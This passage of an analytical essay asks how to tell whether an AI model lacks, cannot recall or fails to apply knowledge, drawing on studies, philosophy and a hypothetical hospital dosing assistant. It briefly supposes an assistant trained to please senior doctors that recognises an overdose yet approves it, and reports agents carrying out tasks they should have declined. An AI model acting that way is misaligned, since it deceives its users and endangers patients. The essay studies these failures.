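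These causes require different tests. If a model cannot carry out a step, doing that step for it should help. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that write a correct algorithm but make mistakes when they follow it themselves. Running the algorithm in a separate program avoids these mistakes, which suggests the models understood the method but could not reliably execute it. Gemma's choice between an infinite value and a finite one is unlikely to be a failure of this kind.

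Inability probably also explains much of the gap that *Scaffolding the Strategist* (Singh, 2026) found in questions about market strategy. The questions used Hotelling's model, in which two firms choose where to locate and what to charge, and customers consider both price and distance. Three of the questions asked for an inference from market data, such as working out a rival's costs from its prices. Another language model judged whether each answer named the right principle and whether it applied that principle correctly. Each model gave 27 answers in each condition, from three questions in three wordings, each asked three times.

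Without extra instructions, GPT-4.1-mini named the right principle in 8 of 27 answers (29.6%) and never applied it correctly. GPT-5-mini named it in 10 (37.0%) and applied it in 5 (18.5%). Applying the principle required a calculation with several steps, so a model could easily fail without disregarding the principle. With only 27 answers, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 13% even if the answers were independent, and answers to the same question are not.

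Singh says that GPT-5-mini's gap closed completely when it had to state principles, make predictions and then decide in separate phases. Under this procedure, it named the principle in 7 answers and applied it in 7. But the paper's table still shows a gap of 14.8%, or 4 answers. Most likely, four answers named the principle without applying it and four others applied it without naming it, which made the totals equal. The model also named the principle less often than before, which would narrow the difference between the totals even if it applied the principle no better.

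If a model overlooks the relevance of something it knows, a hint should help, as one did for many of Gick and Holyoak's students. Some tests of agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) may have found failures of this kind. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gave 17 models pairs of similar tasks, one to carry out and one to decline. On average, the models acted correctly on 80.6% of the first kind but correctly declined only 59.1% of the second. Gemini 3 Flash had the widest gap, at 91.7% and 43.6%. In 16 of the 263 pairs, nearly every model completed the first task, but at most one model correctly declined the second.

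These agents may have missed the detail that made it wrong to act, or they may have noticed it and continued anyway, perhaps because their training rewarded finishing tasks. The success rates are consistent with both explanations. A tester could ask the same model whether the detail is a reason to stop, and then repeat the task with a reminder to check for such details. If the model recognises the problem when asked and abstains after the reminder, it more likely missed the detail the first time than ignored it.

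Thinking before answering may sometimes help a model apply what it knows, as a hint can. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compared whether models judged that a task required an outside tool with whether they actually called the tool. For a version of Qwen3 235B that answers directly, the share of tasks where it judged correctly but failed to act on that judgement was 42.6 percentage points higher than the share with the reverse pattern. For a version that thinks first, the difference was only 2.0 points. Writing out the judgement may have helped the model use it when deciding whether to call the tool, although developers may also have trained the two versions differently.

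Longer tasks make the cause of a failure harder to find. An agent that runs a shop for months may order too little stock because it has not realised that demand has risen, or it may realise this and still place the wrong order. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) proposes to separate these failures by comparing the agent with an ideal decision-maker that has the same information. If the ideal decision-maker also knew the true demand, its advantage would partly reflect information the agent could not have had, not just information the agent failed to use. The method also measures how long the agent's reasoning takes to mention the change in demand, and how often its actions then fit its description of that change. A delay in recognising the change would point to a failure of inference, while a correct description followed by the wrong order would not.

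### Whether stated reasons match the choices

All these methods rely partly on what a model writes about its reasons. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested how well these reasons match the pattern of a model's choices. They gave four models, including GPT-5-mini, pairs of invented drugs, policies or software products. Each option had a low, medium or high rating on each of four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The model chose an option and named the attribute that had mattered most.

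The researchers estimated a weight for each attribute from a set of earlier choices. If *d* is option A's level on an attribute minus option B's, and *β* is the attribute's weight, that attribute contributes *βd* towards choosing A. Suppose the weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 1.0 for safety and 0.8 for durability. If A is one level better on efficacy, while B is two levels better on safety and one on durability, the contributions are 1.5, −2.0 and −0.8, which sum to −1.3. If the model has no general preference for either position, the estimated chance of it choosing A is 1 / (1 + e<sup>1.3</sup>) ≈ 21%. It will probably choose B, mainly because of safety.

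These estimates correctly predicted 80.4% of new choices, so the models were not choosing at random. But the attribute a model named matched the estimated driver only 61.0% of the time.

This figure overstates the mismatch. Freedman and Toni defined the driver as the attribute that most supported the *predicted* choice. When the prediction was wrong, about 20% of the time, that attribute favoured the option the model had rejected. A model that gave a sensible reason for its actual choice would then almost always count as a mismatch. If none of those cases matched, the match rate when the prediction was right would be 61.0 / 80.4 ≈ 76%.

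Close decisions account for some of the remaining disagreement. When the researchers used the actual choice instead, the attribute the model named differed from the one that drove the choice in 42.0% of the closest cases but only 11.0% of the clearest ones. When two attributes contribute almost equally, it means little that a model names the slightly weaker one.

Some mismatches seem to matter. In 314 cases where the attribute the model named differed from the driver, Freedman and Toni removed each from the description in turn. Removing the driver changed the model's choice in 59.2% of cases, while removing the named attribute changed it in 36.0%. So the driver usually had more influence, but the named attribute was often relevant too.

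The models in this study resemble cyclists who steer correctly but describe the steering wrongly, although the mismatch is much milder. Testers can therefore treat a model's stated reason as useful but fallible evidence of what guided its choice. A model that cites safety may have decided mainly on efficacy, and one that never mentions a rule may still have followed it.

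## Whether judging AI systems needs all three terms

Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to suggest doses. The usual dose of an invented drug, Tesmorane, is 20 mg a day, but patients with kidney failure should get 10 mg. The assistant reads the record of a patient with kidney failure and recommends 20 mg. It may never have stored the rule about kidney failure, it may have stored the rule but be unable to recall it, or it may be able to state the rule but not apply it to this patient. The patient gets the same overdose in each case, so hospital staff may wonder why the cause matters.

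A distinction between causes is worth keeping if the causes produce different errors, need different repairs, or lead to different verdicts about the system, such as whether to use it or whether it was dishonest.

### One wrong dose with three possible causes

The three causes do predict different errors. An assistant that never stored the rule should get it wrong however the staff ask, unless it guesses right. If it stored the rule but has trouble recalling it, it should do better with some wordings than others, or with time to think. If it can recall the rule but doesn't apply it, it will answer every question about Tesmorane correctly and still give patients too much. A hospital that checks the assistant only by asking it about dosing rules would miss this last fault.

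The three failures also need different repairs. If the model lacks a rule, developers can train it further on that rule, ideally in varied wordings. If it has trouble recalling the rule, they can let it think before it answers or train it to recall better. If an assistant overlooks the rule's relevance, a standing reminder to check kidney function might be enough.

But one repair can work for all three causes. If the hospital's software adds the rule to every request about Tesmorane, it supplies the information, makes recall unnecessary and hints that the rule matters. The hospital then has little reason to find out which cause was responsible. The repair works only for rules that someone thought to include, though, and it may fail if the model ignores information it has been given, as Gemma 2 did in the button game.

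A dispute about real models shows that finding the cause of a model's errors can change what we conclude from them. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe a test of whether models can track other people's beliefs. Someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model has to work out what this person thinks is inside. GPT-3.5 could pass tests of this kind. But when Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, the model often failed to recognise that the person's belief would be different. Ullman concluded that models probably can't track beliefs. Pi and colleagues then examined the errors and found that many arose because the models had not worked out that people can see what is inside a transparent bag. Telling the models this removed many of the errors.

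The models were therefore better at tracking beliefs than Ullman's results suggested, and worse at drawing everyday consequences from a description. To call this weakness a failure to apply knowledge, a tester would also have to check that the same models could define "transparent".

Which of the three terms matters depends on what we are judging. When the hospital decides whether to use the assistant, it needs to know what doses the assistant gives to patients under normal working conditions. A developer who wants to be sure that a model cannot help anyone make a poison needs to know what the model has stored, because a model that fails the developer's questions may still contain the recipe, and a user may find a cue that brings it out. If the assistant tells a nurse that kidney failure makes no difference to the dose, its statement is false, but to call it dishonest we would need evidence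 that the assistant could have recalled the rule at the time.

### What it would take to know the dose

Philosophers disagree about what knowledge is, so they could disagree about whether the assistant knows the rule. Suppose it correctly answers every direct question about Tesmorane and kidney failure but recommends 20 mg for the patient. The table applies five accounts of knowledge to this case.

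| Account of knowledge | Does the assistant know the rule? |
|---|---|
| A true belief (Crispin Sartwell) | Yes, if its steady answers show that it believes the rule |
| A true belief with good grounds (the traditional account) | Perhaps, if training on reliable text counts as good grounds |
| A basic state that cannot be analysed as belief plus other conditions (Timothy Williamson) | Unclear, because the account gives no list of conditions to check |
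| A true belief that comes from intellectual virtues such as care (Linda Zagzebski) | Doubtful, if it states doses just as firmly when it has little evidence |
| A practical ability to represent a fact and act on it when needed (practicalism) | Only in part, because it does not use the rule for the patient |

The first two accounts give different results if the assistant has confused Tesmorane with another drug that happens to have the same rule, because it would then have a true belief without good grounds. Practicalism is the only one of the five accounts that makes application part of the definition of knowledge. It goes further than Ryle by treating knowledge of facts as a kind of know-how. On this view, storing a trace of the fact and using it to guide action are both parts of knowing it, so an assistant can have some of the parts without the others.

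People would use the word "know" differently depending on which account they accepted, but the hospital would have no reason to expect different doses. The hospital can leave open which account is right as long as it describes what the assistant can and cannot do.

Azzouni (2020) argues that the strict conditions philosophers place on knowledge hold only in special cases, and that we can equally attribute knowledge to children, simple animals and even devices. These devices might include a small program that halves the dose of Tesmorane whenever a nurse ticks a box for kidney failure. The program can state the rule only by giving the dose, so it cannot recall the rule but fail to apply it. Separate terms for storage, recall and application are useful only for systems that can do one without another, as language models can.

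### Whether using a belief is part of having it

Any account of knowledge that requires belief also needs a way to find out what a model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking for a representation in the model's internal activity that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. They set four conditions that a representation can meet to different degrees, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief.

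*Accuracy* means that the representation is mostly right about settled facts that the model should have learned. *Coherence* means that it marks different wordings of a claim the same way and the claim's denial the opposite way. If it marks "halve Tesmorane in kidney failure" as true, it should mark "do not halve Tesmorane in kidney failure" as false. *Uniformity* means that researchers can read it in the same way for different subjects, such as drugs and cities. *Use* means that the model tends to rely on the representation when generating text.

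Accuracy is not enough without coherence. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined Azaria and Mitchell's probes for truth and noticed that the original statements contained no negations. The probes were right more than 80% of the time on a set of common facts, but their accuracy fell to 40–60% when negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" were included, even if the probes had some training on other negated sentences. They had probably learned to detect something that correlated with truth in the original statements, rather than truth itself.

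Uniformity may also be hard to satisfy. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the activity pattern separating true from false can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein regard this as weak evidence against uniformity, and think better methods of reading a model's activity may reveal a uniform representation where simple probes do not.

A made-up case illustrates what it means for a model to use a representation. Someone about to go out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then shift the activity that represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model now recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it had been using the representation. In a real experiment, Marks and Tegmark made a similar change while a model was judging whether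 statements such as "Paris is in France" were true.

The real experiment tested recognition, since the model only had to judge a sentence it was given. The umbrella case tests applied knowledge, because the request never mentions that umbrellas keep people dry. Both count as use, so a model could largely meet the condition by answering questions while giving patients the wrong dose. Herrmann and Levinstein also require only that a model *tend* to use the representation. Believing something therefore involves applying it to some extent, as it did for Ryle. But a single failure to apply a belief does not show that the model lacks it, and assessors still need a way to describe that failure.

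A system that acts wrongly may still have used the relevant belief. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help a system that aims to deceive as well as one that aims to inform, although the two will say different things. For example, suppose training has rewarded the assistant for agreeing with senior doctors. It might use the rule to work out that a doctor's proposed dose is too high, and then approve the dose anyway. Changing its representation of the rule could alter what it writes in its thinking but not its final answer. So a tester has to know something about a system's aims before concluding from its actions that it does not use its beliefs.

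They wrote in 2024 that models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs, partly because models did not plan far ahead. This is less true of agents that carry out long tasks with software tools, which give testers many more decisions to observe. But testers still have to separate an agent's beliefs from its goals, and a longer record of wrong doses would not show which of the two caused them.

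### Doubts about whether models know anything

One argument that language models lack knowledge is that they only predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a process selects for with how the resulting system works. Evolution selects for reproduction, yet it produced people who keep track of the truth about many things, because doing so helped them survive and reproduce. Training on prediction might similarly produce a model that tracks the truth because doing so improves its predictions. Keller and Eisenmann also argue that a simple training objective does not rule out cognition. Herrmann and Levinstein's reply answers the argument, but it does not establish that any model has beliefs.

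In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) offer a different argument. They claim that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only because the speaker has certain intentions, and that models lack those intentions. In one of their examples, Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Most people would say her statement is false, even if everyone around her assumed she meant the cricket bat, so her intention seems to determine what she said.

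The same problem could arise in medicine if the assistant wrote, "Give Tesmorane with the diuretic, and halve it in kidney failure." If a doctor wrote this, "it" would refer to whichever drug she had in mind, but if the assistant has no intentions, there is no fact about which drug "it" refers to.

Other philosophers reply that a model could borrow meanings from the people whose language it has learned, just as we can talk about Aristotle without having met him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that borrowing sometimes works. If Sita overhears that a bat is stuck in a window and passes this on, her words mean whatever the first speaker meant. But they think such cases are rare, and a model that has learned from millions of sentences about both kinds of bat usually has no particular speaker to borrow from.

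Their claim that models lack the right intentions rests partly on how developers train models, so the reply about evolution applies to it, but not to their claim that meaning requires intentions.

Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument succeeds, it would change less in practice than one might expect, because they agree that people can acquire true beliefs and even knowledge from a model's output. A nurse who reads "10 mg" and interprets it as she would a colleague's note gets the right dose. Recall would then mean producing text that a reader correctly takes as the answer. It would be harder to say that the model had asserted anything or lied. Applied knowledge would be the least affected of the three terms, because whether an assistant sets an infusion pump to the right dose doesn't depend on what its words mean.

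DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, would assess a model's outputs as claims to knowledge without attributing beliefs to the model. For example, a model with no access to shipping data may tell a customer that a parcel should arrive in three to five days. The estimate could be correct, but the model has no justification for it.

This approach identifies a fault that the three terms don't cover. In one of DeVilling's examples, a model has 70% confidence in each of 50 answers and gets 35 right, so its confidence matches its accuracy. But if it says "The answer is X" every time, people who trust it will be wrong 30% of the time. The model doesn't express its uncertainty, and better storage, recall or application would not necessarily correct that. A hospital should therefore check whether the assistant says when it is unsure of a dose.

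Assessing outputs in this way still requires some facts about the system. We can call the parcel estimate unjustified only because we know that the model had no shipping data, and objecting to its firm wording requires some measure of the model's confidence. Even an assessor who avoids the word "belief" has to ask what information the system has and whether the system can retrieve it.

### Whether a table of scores is enough

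Assessors could also drop the three terms because a table of scores gives the same information in more detail. Suppose a hospital tests three assistants on the Tesmorane rule many times, with these made-up results:

| What the assistant receives | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A direct question about the dose in kidney failure | 5% correct | 30% correct | 98% correct |
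| The same question after the opening of the drug's leaflet | 6% | 95% | 99% |
| A patient's record and a request for a dose | 4% | 25% | 35% |
| The same record with a reminder to check kidney function | 5% | 30% | 96% |
| The same record with the rule included | 97% | 97% | 97% |

Saying that A has not stored the rule, B has trouble recalling it and C does not apply it without help summarises their columns in the table, but leaves out useful details, such as how little the reminder helps B. The table is a version of Elga and Rayo's access table with a probability in each cell. Unlike Calderon and colleagues' profiles, it needs no pass mark.

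A label adds something only if it predicts results not yet in the table. "Trouble with recall" predicts that B will do better if it can think before answering. In Calderon and colleagues' study, thinking helped models recover a much larger share of the facts they had encoded than of those they had not. A wrong answer to a bare question would not have shown which facts thinking was likely to recover. However, a single score for how strongly a model holds each fact might have predicted the same result. The study therefore supports tracking stored information but does not show that storage and recall are separate states.

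"Does not apply it" is a less informative label. It suggests that reminders will help C with other drugs. They should if C overlooks the patient's kidneys, but not if it cannot do the arithmetic or disregards the rule. Potemkin rates also vary so much by task and subject that a general finding of poor application is little help in predicting where a model will fail next. For C, "gives the usual dose unless someone mentions the kidneys" would be a more useful description than "lacks applied knowledge".

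Tables cover only the conditions that somebody has tested. This limitation matters little if the hospital can test the assistant on cases like those it will handle. It matters much more to the developer worried about poison recipes, because a user may try cues that the developer did not think of. The term "stored information" is useful there because it refers to what might appear under untested cues. Adding a row for the model's answers after further training would not solve the problem, since training changes the parameters and the row would describe a different model.

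### Notebooks, databases and the context window

Many AI systems can also use information outside the model's parameters. The hospital could give its assistant a database of dosing rules, along with software that finds the relevant ones and adds them to the prompt. The system as a whole then has the rule about Tesmorane, even if it isn't stored in the model's parameters.

Andy Clark and David Chalmers raised a similar question about people in *The Extended Mind* (1998). In their example, Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes useful information in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address in it and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled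 it.

Clark and Chalmers count only some written facts as part of a person's mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he relies on it constantly, can consult it easily and trusts what it says without checking. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it down, although they are less sure that this is necessary.

The hospital's database meets some of these conditions. If the software searches it for every prescription, the assistant relies on it as regularly as Otto relies on his notebook. If the model has to decide when to search, its reliance is less regular than Otto's, because it may fail to search when it should. The model may also give a dose from its parameters instead of the one in the document, or use a document that somebody has tampered with. The model also did not accept the entries beforehand, since other people wrote them.

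An assessor does not have to decide whether the database is part of the assistant's mind. What patients receive depends on the whole system when everything is working, but if the connection to the database fails, it depends on the model alone. The hospital should test both. The same three faults can occur in either place:

| Fault | In the model's parameters | In the database |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is missing | Training did not leave any trace of it | No document contains it |
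| The system cannot reach it | The question does not bring it out | The search returns the wrong document |
| The system does not use it | The model can state the rule but gives the usual dose | The model receives the right document but gives the usual dose |

Staff can more easily tell missing information from unreachable information in the database, because they can open it and look. With parameters, they have to infer what the model stored from its answers or from probes.

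Text in the context window fits the human terms less well. Suppose a nurse tells an AI assistant that a patient has kidney failure, then asks for a dose an hour later in the same conversation. A human colleague would have to remember the kidney failure, but the model may still have the nurse's words in its context window. In that case, answering is more like consulting notes than recalling, even though her latest question doesn't mention the kidney failure.

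The context window is also temporary. In a new conversation, the assistant won't have the nurse's report unless the software saved it and supplies it again. The hospital may also be running dozens of conversations with the same model at once, and the assistant can use the fact that a patient has kidney failure in one conversation but have no access to it in another.
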